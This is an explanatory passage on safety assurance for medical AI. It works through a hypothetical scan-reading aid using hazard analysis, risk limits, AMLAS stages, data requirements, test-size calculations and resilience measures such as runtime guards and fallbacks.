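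### A hazard analysis of computer-aided diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to clinicians' use of diagnostic software. The analysis covers only the clinician and the software, and leaves out data quality, algorithm failures and the imaging equipment.

They listed five hazards: the clinician relies on the software too much, distrusts it too much, or misunderstands its output; the software's explanations are unclear or inconsistent; or communication breaks down. They then examined five control actions, such as "clinician verifies the diagnosis", and found 12 ways these could be unsafe and 22 scenarios that could lead to these unsafe actions. In one scenario, the software gives a technically correct explanation that does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case, and the clinician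 misreads it.

From this they derived six guidelines for designers:

- Make explanations clear.
- Show what the software is doing and how confident it is.
- Let clinicians ask for more explanation.
- Discourage both too much and too little trust.
- Point out explanations that conflict.
- Keep the clinician's mental workload low.

Each guideline is linked to particular unsafe actions, so a designer can see which danger a screen feature is meant to prevent. The list of hazards is less convincing. One listed hazard, "Clinician relies too heavily on the software", resembles "operator is distracted", which Leveson and Thomas give as an example of a cause mistaken for a hazard. A hazard in their sense would be closer to "a patient with skin cancer has a harmless mole on record".

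Hagiwara and colleagues also built a prototype screen and tested one idea behind it. Different methods can estimate which parts or features of an image most affected a model's output. If two methods give different results, the screen could warn the clinician to look again. The test used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight regions of the image had an average overlap of only 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two methods that score medical concepts agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70, but this varied a lot between images.

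These results support the warning only weakly. The study treats a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement. For the highlighted regions, the average was 0.13 and the variance 0.01, so nearly every image would trigger a warning, and clinicians could not tell from the warnings which images deserved a second look. In the study's illustration, a score of 0.363 prompts a clinician to re-examine an unusual mole, although 0.363 is far above the average. The study also did not measure whether the model was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed, and it acknowledges that explanations can agree on a wrong answer.

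No clinicians took part in the study, so it does not show how many of the software's mistakes they would catch. For the scan aid, that number matters as much as the model's accuracy. Hagiwara and colleagues plan to run user studies later. Their list of unsafe actions and their guidelines are still a useful checklist for anyone designing such a screen.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Health software teams often rate each hazard on a grid. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* describes a typical one with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. A grid helps a team decide which hazards to deal with first, but "unlikely" is too vague for engineers, who need a number to work out how accurate a model has to be.

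One way to choose the number is to require that a new system be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Burton and McDermid discuss this principle (GAMAB, from the French) and note that it works only if someone has data on the old system. A hospital may not know how many cases its clinicians miss today, because it learns of a missed case only if the patient returns.

People may also demand more of a machine than of a person. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than a death in an accident started by a human driver. Scale matters too, since a risk that seems minor in one clinic may be intolerable when the same software runs in thousands.

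In the invented example, the hospital and its regulator decide to tolerate at most 1 missed case per 100,000 scans. This average can hide differences between groups of patients. Burton and McDermid argue that a single measure, such as accidents per hour, becomes less useful as systems and their surroundings grow more varied. They recommend several indicators that people can estimate during design and observe in use. The hospital might add limits on false alarms and waiting times, and a separate limit on missed cases for each group.

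### Dividing the requirements between the AI, equipment and people

The hospital can now work out how good the AI has to be. A patient goes undiagnosed if three things happen together: the scan shows the disease, the AI misses it, and the clinician fails to catch the AI's mistake. Suppose that clinicians catch 90% of the AI's misses, so that 10% get past them. If the AI misses 1% of diseased cases, the probability of a missed case per scan is

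0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

which is exactly 1 in 100,000. The AI may therefore miss at most 1% of diseased cases. Whether a particular model meets that limit is a question for the development layer.

The calculation is only as good as the 90%. If clinicians come to defer to the AI and catch only half of its misses, five times as many patients go undiagnosed, with no change in the model. To make up for this, the AI would have to miss no more than 0.2% of diseased cases. Other changes have similar effects:

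| Situation | Diseased cases per 100,000 scans | Missed by the AI | Caught by clinicians | Undiagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clinicians defer to the AI | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The disease is five times as common | 5,000 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Clinicians also wrongly dismiss 1 in 1,000 of the AI's correct warnings | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | about 2 |

The last row is easy to overlook because the multiplication leaves it out, but it shows that too little trust in the AI can be as harmful as too much. The AI correctly marks 990 of the 1,000 diseased cases. If clinicians dismiss just one of those 990, the number of undiagnosed patients doubles.

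Engineers use fault tree analysis to find such omissions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a fault tree as a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the failure, such as the AI's miss and the clinician's, while an OR gate joins events when any one is enough, such as a wrongly dismissed warning or a result in the wrong patient's record. The planned misses already use up the whole limit of 1 in 100,000, so the hospital has to demand a better AI or better checking to leave room for the other causes of failure.

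The 90% also has to refer to the scans the AI misses. Clinicians working alone might find 95% of all diseased cases but a much smaller share of the AI's misses, because faint or unusual tumours are hard for both to detect. Clinicians are therefore probably more likely to miss a tumour when the AI has missed it, which would mean the two failures are not independent.

Some requirements can be assigned to ordinary software, which can count the images, match names and raise an alarm when a result is missing. Engineers know how to check such software thoroughly. Requirements for people need more care, because an instruction to "check the AI's result" does not give a clinician the means to do it. In the handbook's aircraft example, the crew has to switch off the automatic brakes if they malfunction. Leveson and Thomas ask what the crew must know to do this, and conclude that the aircraft has to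 report brake faults. By the same reasoning, clinicians need enough time for each scan and a clear view of the images. It may also help if they record their own opinion before they see the AI's result.

### Checking the residual risk of the whole

Safeguards can create hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which can fail. Engineers then have to analyse the new hazard, revise the requirements, and repeat until nothing changes. In the hospital, if an "Are you sure?" pop-up appeared after every scan, clinicians could soon start clicking it away without reading it. Hagiwara and colleagues recognise this problem in their prototype, where clinicians might rely on the short on-screen summary and ignore the evidence behind it.

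Finally, the assessors have to compare the residual risk of the whole arrangement with the limit. Waiting for results from ordinary use is a poor way to do this. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would have only about ten AI misses, so it could take years to notice that clinicians were catching five of them instead of nine. Nobody may ever find out about the misses that clinicians don't catch.

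A planned study would be faster. The hospital could take fifty old scans in which the AI missed the disease and the diagnosis is now certain, and mix them into clinicians' normal work. Fifty scans would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 50%, but not from one of 85%. Clinicians who know they are being studied may look more carefully than usual, so the study could overestimate their usual catch rate. The hospital would also have to repeat it periodically, since trust in the AI may grow with use. The resilience layer covers drift in the model's accuracy and what staff do when the software stops working.

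### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

In this example, the limit on the AI's errors comes from an analysis of everything around it. Many AI developers start instead by trying to make the model itself trustworthy. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) explains the difference, and *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues strongly for the first approach, safe use.

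Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can justify trust in ordinary critical software because they know exactly how it works, but nobody understands a large learned model that well. Testing cannot make up for this when people need very high confidence, as their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also stresses. Further training removes some faults but leaves very many rare ones. Engineers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes fail, and surround it with checks and backups that keep a failure from causing harm.

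Winther and Fredriksen illustrate this with a car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a comfortable distance from the car ahead, while radar and a few simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI makes a mistake, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is much less serious than a crash. They suggest that lane keeping could also work without AI if cars followed a cable under the road, although installing the cable would be expensive.

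For the scan aid, the clinician is this kind of check. Without a clinician, the AI could be allowed to miss at most 0.1% of diseased cases. If a clinician catches 90% of the AI's misses, that limit rises to 1%, but somebody still has to prove that the AI meets it. A clinician who has already seen the AI's answer is also a less independent check than a radar. Winther and Fredriksen's paper does not cover the interaction between people and AI.

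The argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. A guard can detect danger in a nuclear reactor from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, but no similar set of measurements covers everything a language model might write or do. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct behaviour is difficult to specify or check in such systems, and that the checker will often have to be another AI. Two models that learned from similar data may well make the same mistakes.

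The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where people will use it, so cannot specify the intended use or list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby leave that work to whoever builds a particular application. But application builders cannot use the model safely unless someone has also studied the model itself, because they need reliable facts about it. Many of those facts can come only from its developer.

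Misuse is the hardest case. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for safety in a particular setting and "upstream" for concerns that go beyond any one setting, such as a model that explains how to make bombs or evades human control. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor) compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where it is used.

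Cullen's position seems more reasonable. A hospital has good reason to install a guard, but someone who wants to build a bomb will not install one. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody else can install a guard for them either. Bloomfield and Rushby would put much of the protection against such people outside the model, including in society's ability to adapt and recover. That may limit the damage, but the model should still refuse to help them.

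A hospital that builds its scan aid on a general-purpose model needs both kinds of evidence. It can itself measure how many of the aid's mistakes its clinicians catch. But if an update changes which mistakes the aid makes, that measurement is out of date, and the hospital may not know unless the developer announces the change.

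## What does the development layer check?

In the development layer, assessors check whether the makers specified, built and tested the data, model and software well enough for others to believe that the AI meets the limit set in the system layer. In the scan-reading example, that limit is that the AI may miss at most 1% of diseased cases.

Much of the scan aid is ordinary software that fetches images, matches names and displays results. Engineers have long experience checking such software, and their methods help show what is missing when a program learns its behaviour from examples.

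### The "4+1" principles for ordinary software

Aircraft, railways and cars each have their own software safety standards. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, find the same few principles behind all of them, and use real failures and designs to explain each one:

1. *Engineers must write safety requirements for the specific ways in which software can contribute to a hazard.* Some infusion pumps registered one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be "correct" would not have drawn anyone's attention to this.
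2. *Detailed requirements must keep the intent of the general ones.* In 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To prevent the spoilers on its wings from opening in the air, the software waited for more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear, or for the wheels to turn faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down leaning to one side, and its wheel slid on the water without spinning fast enough. The software did exactly what its detailed requirements specified, but the aircraft ran off the runway and two people died.
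3. *The software must meet its requirements.* NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander to a false touchdown signal like the one in the STPA example. Engineers had not tested the software enough with such signals.
4. *Engineers must find and deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody intended.* In a Boeing 777, the software correctly ignored a failed accelerometer, but lost the record of the failure when it restarted. Four years later the backup failed too. The software went back to the first accelerometer, and the autopilot acted on its false readings.

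The last principle is that confidence in the software must match its contribution to risk. It is called "4+1" because it applies to the other four. The Boeing 777 has no further protection if its primary flight computers fail, so its makers produced very rigorous evidence, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant, the computer that protects the reactor has an independent hard-wired backup, so less rigorous evidence was enough.

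IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, turns similar ideas into tasks. Under the 2006 standard, as amended in 2015, the manufacturer first assigns the software a class. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B is for software that could contribute to lesser injuries, and class A is for software that poses no unacceptable risk. The scan aid would probably be in class C, because a missed tumour can kill. Its manufacturer would have to plan the work, write requirements, design the software down to its smallest units, test the units and the complete software, control changes and resolve reported problems. It would also have to keep records that link each safety measure to a requirement and a test. The standard leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer and does not cover the final validation of the device.

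### Why these methods fail for a learned model

The scan aid must not put a result in the wrong patient's record. A programmer can turn that into a rule that compares names and dates of birth, a reviewer can read the few lines of code that apply it, and a tester can try it with mismatched records.

No such chain exists for "recognise the disease on a scan". Developers give the model thousands of labelled scans, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers in the model until its answers match the labels. Nobody can identify which of those numbers deal with small, faint tumours.

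The first principle still works, since the hazard analysis produced the 1% limit. The second largely fails because examples replace detailed requirements. If the training scans include no small tumours, a requirement is in effect missing, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading the specification. For the third principle, engineers have to rely mainly on tests. The fourth becomes much harder because the model may have learned something nobody intended, such as recognising the scanner instead of the disease, and reading the code would not reveal this.

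*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) cites an analysis of existing development standards that found similar gaps. Requirements are hard to trace, machine learning does not follow the usual life cycle, and the standards lack methods for verifying data sets. A manufacturer could therefore follow IEC 62304 carefully for the training program and still train the model on wrongly labelled scans.

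### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS was designed to fill these gaps. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each ends with a piece of the safety argument, which the team writes by filling in the blanks of a GSN template. The process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians. For the scan aid, the stages might look like this:

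| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The AI component meets the safety requirements that the system layer gave it | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the hospital, scanners and software | The description omits a scanner that the hospital uses |
| Requirements | The model's measurable targets express those safety requirements | Expert reviews, simulations | The target is 99% accuracy, which a model can reach by calling every scan normal |
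| Data | The data are good enough to develop and test the model | Data requirements, a log of how the team collected the data, checks of the data | Nobody has checked the labels |
| Learning | The developers chose and trained the model suitably, and it meets its targets in their own tests | Development log, internal test results | The model does well only on scans like those in training |
| Verification | The model meets its targets on data that the developers have not seen | Independent test results, and proofs where possible | Scans of the same patient are in both the training and test data |
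| Deployment | The model still meets the safety requirements inside the hospital's system | Tests on the hospital's equipment, a log of assumptions | The hospital runs a compressed version that makes more mistakes |

The team can return to an earlier stage at any time. For example, if verification shows that the aid misses tumours in blurred images, the team may need to collect more blurred images and retrain the model.

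*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies all six stages to an imaginary stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The hazard analysis leads to three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The paper then turns these into a single target, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The detector must meet this target in rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or half hidden.

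This translation is the weakest step in the example. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold rarely captures safety. In a combined score, few false detections could make up for too many missed signs, so the team has to show separately that 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements. The 95% figure can also mislead because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A detector could find nineteen of twenty signs in every frame, always miss the one behind a branch, and still score 95%.

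In the later stages, the team discovers that its images come from Germany and removes those with signs that British roads do not have. It has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones. Testers increase the simulated fog until the detector fails, and compare that level with the fog the car is likely to drive through. Finally, they repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which needs a compressed version of the model.

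The scan aid's main target is easier to set. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it marks as suspicious, must be at least 99%, and it also needs a limit on false alarms. The type of mistake also matters. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test of an eye-disease system in which the model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist made the same mistake 20 times. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference.

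The evidence for AMLAS still comes mostly from worked examples and early applications. Paterson and colleagues are running further case studies, and they list how to set precise safety targets as an open question. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022), the two healthcare developers had not explicitly derived their targets from system hazards.

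### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to the same problem "learning assurance". According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency's early guidance shifted attention to whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and to how the model learns. It described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform well enough on new data in operation.

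Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, whose middle strokes represent training the model and verifying it. The developers then convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft and verify that version too.

AMLAS and learning assurance therefore cover many of the same topics, including data, training, independent checks and deployment. They differ mainly in what they produce. AMLAS produces a safety argument, and its users have to justify why their evidence is sufficient. EASA sets objectives for applicants for its approval, and which ones apply depends partly on how much the AI does. A hospital supplier could use AMLAS to write its safety case and EASA's objectives to check it for gaps.

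EASA is still developing its guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA (2026) then released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until August. It adds Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The new guidance therefore has a wider technical scope than AMLAS, which focuses on models that learn from labelled examples.

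Learning assurance depends on a clear description of the conditions in which the AI has to work, because without one nobody could tell whether the data are representative. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on writing this description, and proposes a method. For the scan aid, the description would start from the intended use.

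### What makes the data good enough?

AMLAS sets requirements for four properties of the data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

*Relevance* means the data resemble what the model will process in use. The scan aid's data should come from the two named scanner models, because other machines may process images differently. If the developers use scans from another country, they have to consider how its patients, equipment and referral rules differ.

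*Completeness* means that the data cover the conditions listed in the requirements. For example, Hawkins and colleagues consider 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Most teams cannot collect data for every combination, so they have to list the gaps and explain why each is acceptable.

*Accuracy* depends heavily on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a retina model in which errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. For the scan aid, labels from a single clinician would be especially risky. If the clinician missed a tumour, the scan would be labelled "healthy", and the model would learn to miss similar ones. A test with labels from the same source would count those mistakes as correct answers. Biopsies and later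 follow-up would give better labels.

*Balance* means that the data include enough examples of each class and each relevant group. Only 1 in 100 of the hospital's scans shows the disease, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about 100 diseased cases, and the developers may need to add more for training. Patient groups can also be unbalanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male. Such a model may do well on average but much worse for women, so developers should report its results for each group separately.

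### Why must developers not see the test data?

AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers use the first to train and adjust the model, and the second to compare candidate models. They must not see the third, the verification data, because they might then fix the particular cases the model gets wrong without fixing the underlying weakness.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the developers or the model. It can easily happen by accident. For example, if the team puts one of a patient's scans in the training data and another in the test data, the model might recognise the patient's anatomy. The team should therefore divide the data by patient, and preferably also test with patients from another hospital.

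Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to include an unusually large share of difficult cases. The miss rate on difficult scans will probably be higher than in ordinary use, so the scan aid needs two independent tests, one with difficult cases to find where it fails and one with a representative sample to estimate how often it fails.

### How many diseased cases does the test need?

Suppose the aid finds the disease in every case in the representative test. How many cases must the test include to show that the aid's miss rate is below 1%?

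If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the aid would find each diseased case with probability 0.99, and would find all *n* cases with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05. The smallest suitable *n* is therefore

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which rounds up to 299. A model that misses 1% or more of diseased cases would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

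Stricter limits, such as the 0.2% and 0.1% that apply when clinicians catch fewer of the AI's misses or none, need much larger tests.

| Limit on the miss rate | Diseased cases needed, with no misses | Approximate number of ordinary scans that would include them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30,000 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 million |

The test can also fail good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases. The team has to choose the number of cases and the number of misses allowed in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good would let more bad models pass.

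The calculation holds only if the cases are independent. If the 299 scans came from 30 patients, about ten each, a model that found a patient's tumour in one scan would probably find it in that patient's other scans too. The test would provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, and finding the disease in all 30 would show only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%.

The test cases must also be representative of the cases the aid will be used on. If they all come from patients whose tumours clinicians found at once, the test leaves out the faint tumours that the aid is most likely to miss. Adding more cases of the same kind would not fix this. The hospital should instead take all diseased cases from a certain period, including those diagnosed only later.

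Developers need to calculate the miss rate separately for small groups. If only 30 of the 299 patients are under 40, finding the disease in all 30 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9.5% for that group. Showing a rate below 1% for every group requires 299 patients with the disease in each. If developers cannot find that many, they can add more hospitals, narrow the intended use, or state that the evidence for the group is weaker.

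Finally, the calculation assumes that the team tests one model once. Suppose it instead tries twenty models, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on the same cases. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 64%. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Developers should therefore use the internal test data to choose a model and save the verification data for the end.

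### Can a good process make up for limited testing?

Testing can show that the scan aid meets its 1% limit, but some limits are too strict to confirm this way. A common target is less than one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft systems whose failure could cause a crash. By the same reasoning, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to log those hours, and a change to the software could make much of that data irrelevant.

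Engineers therefore also rely on evidence about the process, such as design reviews, qualified staff and controlled changes. But following a good process does not prove that the product is safe. The Warsaw aircraft's software met its specification, and Hawkins, Habli and Kelly warn that engineers can lose sight of a standard's purpose when they concentrate on showing compliance. Process evidence is also hard to quantify. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) note in *Software safety* that engineers typically specify the safety of a whole system as failure rates, but there is no agreed way to convert a list of completed reviews into such a rate.

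The accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for modern aircraft is a good argument for strict processes, but it does not show which parts of the process matter. It also provides little evidence about machine learning, which has no comparable history and needs different methods.

Mathematical proof can sometimes help where testing is not enough. Researchers have proved that a neural network for avoiding collisions between drones does not give inconsistent alerts in certain regions. But such methods do not yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses, according to Paterson and colleagues. The proven property may also have little practical use. For example, a car maker may know that a model's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06, but still not know how well the model will work in rain.

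AMLAS uses test results to support the claim that the model meets its targets, and process evidence to give reasons to trust those results. For example, a perfect score on 299 cases means little if the developers had already seen those cases. Records of who had access to the data can reveal this when the test data alone may not. This division seems right for the scan aid, but even a good process cannot replace a test that the team could have run. Where the target is too strict to test, it is often better to change the system so that less depends on the model.

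### What if the maker buys a general-purpose model?

Suppose the scan aid's maker builds it on a general-purpose model from an AI company and cannot inspect the training data. Medical software often includes parts that its manufacturer did not write, which IEC 62304 calls "software of unknown provenance". The standard requires the manufacturer to specify what it needs from these parts and, for the higher classes, to review published lists of their known faults. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) goes further and sets out what software suppliers should disclose to support a safety case for defence equipment, including for existing software.

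These approaches work best when the purchased part has a clear specification. A database, for example, has documented functions that its supplier can test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose models are different because their developers train them on simple objectives, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what they can do. The supplier may never have specified how well the model should read scans.

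The stages of AMLAS help to sort out what the maker can do, although AMLAS is not aimed at large language models. Scoping and requirements hardly change, because the hazards and the 1% limit do not depend on who trained the model. For the data and learning stages, the maker lacks most of the usual evidence. It can document only its own work, such as the instructions it gives the model, the settings, and any further training on its own scans. It has to ask the supplier about data sources, known weaknesses and results for different groups of patients. If the supplier considers these secret, an independent auditor might be able to inspect them.

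The safety argument then depends much more on verification, which also becomes harder. The supplier may have trained the model on public collections of scans, so the maker should test it on unpublished scans, preferably ones taken after the model was trained. The maker should also swap some images between patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, to check that the model uses them. Some models give different answers to the same question. Asking about each of 30 patients ten times would measure this variation, but the sample would still be 30 cases, not 300.

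The test result applies only to the version the maker tested, with the same instructions and settings. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model in ways its users cannot control. The contract should therefore let the maker keep a fixed version and require notice of changes. Checking updates after release belongs to the resilience layer. A maker that can download and run the model itself avoids unannounced updates, but may still not know what data the model was trained on.

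With enough independent cases, a maker could show that a purchased model misses fewer than 1% of diseased cases. Showing a miss rate below 0.01% would require almost 30,000 diseased cases, and the maker would have little process evidence to support the result. The maker could instead train its own smaller model to read the scans and use the purchased model only for less critical work, such as drafting the letter that invites a patient for further tests.

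## What does the resilience layer check?

In the resilience layer, assessors check whether the system stays safe after release, or returns to safety soon enough, when files arrive damaged, servers fail, attackers interfere or hospitals buy new equipment. In the scan-reading example, suppose the aid has passed its tests with a miss rate below 1%. The hospital also needs reasons to believe that the rate will still be below 1% next year, and a plan for what to do if it rises.

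### Robustness, fault tolerance and resilience

People often use these three words interchangeably, but they describe different things:

- *Robustness* means that the output stays correct despite a disturbance. If a patient moves and the image blurs slightly, a robust aid still finds the tumour.
- *Fault tolerance* means that the system behaves safely even though part of it has failed. If the aid's server crashes, an alarm sounds and clinicians read the waiting scans themselves.
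- *Resilience*, in the narrow sense, means that the system and the people around it adapt and recover. If the aid has been missing tumours for a month, the hospital finds the affected patients, calls them back and fixes the cause.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as moving between four states. It starts in the OK state, and a fault moves it into an error state, where something inside is wrong but no harm has occurred yet. Fault tolerance is meant to return it to OK. If that does not work, the system fails, either safely (a faulty train stops) or unsafely (the train crashes). People can restore the system after either kind of failure, but after a crash this may include redesigning the signals.

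Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on fault tolerance because nobody can yet rule out faults in a learned model. They consider resilience a suitable main strategy only where some failures are acceptable.

Fault tolerance works only if something detects the error. A missed tumour is much harder to detect than a crashed server, because the result looks just like a healthy patient's.

### What people and organisations contribute

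In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) studied the organisational side of resilience in English healthcare. The study draws on 40 interviews with 35 people between August 2019 and August 2021. Seventeen of them worked in regulation or national governance, and the rest included developers, clinicians and hospital managers. Macrae sorted the risks they described into five kinds and paired each risk with a source of resilience. The table gives one risk of each kind and its paired source of resilience, applied to the scan aid.

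| Kind | Source of risk | Source of resilience | Example for the scan aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety depends on people staying constantly alert | AI supports people's attention | The aid checks scans that clinicians have already read |
| Organisational | Staff get too little support in supervising the AI | Training, and the power to overrule it | Clinicians can change a result without asking a manager |
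| Technological | Nothing else can do the AI's job | Simple backups | The hospital keeps enough staff who can read scans unaided |
| Epistemic (what people know) | Nobody asks the users what they have noticed | Users' experience reaches those in charge | Radiographers report that images look different after an update |
| Cultural | People assume that existing safeguards are reliable | People expect failures and plan for them | The hospital pays for regular audits from the first day |

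The cultural pair came from a disagreement between a developer and clinicians. The developer thought the risks were minimal because nobody would use AI without supervision. The clinicians replied that people in some fields, such as radiology, have ways of finding one another's mistakes, but people in many other fields do not. The clinicians' view seems safer, since supervision is a barrier that can fail.

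The interviews are good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but they do not measure whether the remedies work. Each mechanism therefore needs its own evidence.

### Input checks

The simplest protection is to refuse unsuitable input. The scan aid could check that the file opens, that no images are missing, and that the scan comes from one of the two named scanner models with a software version the manufacturer has tested. Engineers can test these checks thoroughly by sending damaged files and false version numbers.

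The version number matters because an update to a scanner can change its images. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) examined this for models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. Some models coped well with the updated software, while others generalised poorly. An assessor therefore cannot assume either result, and the aid should stop accepting scans from the updated machine until someone has tested the aid on those scans.

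It is harder to check whether an image is too unusual for the model. Low confidence is a good reason to call a clinician, but sending only low-confidence cases would miss some errors, because neural networks can be highly confident and wrong, as a technologist in Macrae's study warned. To test a check for unusual images, engineers can mix in scans of other body parts, scans with metal implants and scans from unlisted machines. They then count how many of these the check rejects and how many good scans it rejects by mistake.

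### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks what the system does while it runs. When engineers cannot prove in advance that a learned model is safe, they can check each situation as it arises and intervene if a check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby call this runtime verification, and they call the checking component a guard.

A guard works well for an AI-controlled drone that has to stay within a certain area. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the boundary. Neither uses AI, so engineers can verify both with established methods. The claim that the drone stays inside the area then depends very little on the AI.

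A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the same AI as the rest of the car, it will not react to a pedestrian the AI has missed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle and back, so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. A guard that relied on that software's predictions would have had no useful prediction to check.

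The scan aid has the same difficulty. A monitor can easily check that every scan gets a result within ten minutes, but it would have to read the scan to check that a "normal" result is correct.

### Simpler fallback systems and layered verification

When a check fails, something else has to take over. In a nuclear plant, the control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches its safe limits, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the plant exceeds them. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target. The limitation system is still worth having because it helps avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

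Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for AI. In a self-driving car, it could have three layers:

1. The main AI plans the route and drives.
2. A second AI system concentrates on safety. It preferably has its own sensors, or at least different software for interpreting them, and can overrule the first.
3. A conventional emergency system, without AI, brakes if a collision is close.

Suppose a cardboard box is on the road. The main AI recognises it and is prepared to drive over it. The third layer, the emergency system, detects only an unknown obstacle and would brake hard at the last moment. The second layer also treats the box as an unknown obstacle, but notices it earlier and changes lanes. The strong safety claim depends on the third layer, and the second layer makes abrupt emergency interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

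A backup protects people only from the hazards it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against hitting the car ahead, but none against side-on collisions at junctions. They suggest several specialised backups, such as one for dense traffic and another for motorways, with a reliable detector to choose between them.

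When the scan aid fails, clinicians have to read every scan without help, because there is no simple program to fall back on. This may be hard. Macrae's participants pointed out that hospitals redesign their services around AI, for example by giving patients results while they are still in the room. The hospital then cannot easily replace the AI if it fails or its supplier closes. Suppose a scan takes a clinician one minute with the aid and three minutes without it. The hospital's 500 daily scans then need about 8 hours of clinicians' time on a normal day and 25 hours when the aid is down. A drill on an ordinary weekday would show whether the hospital can find the extra 17 hours, or at least read the urgent scans in time.

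### Handover to a person

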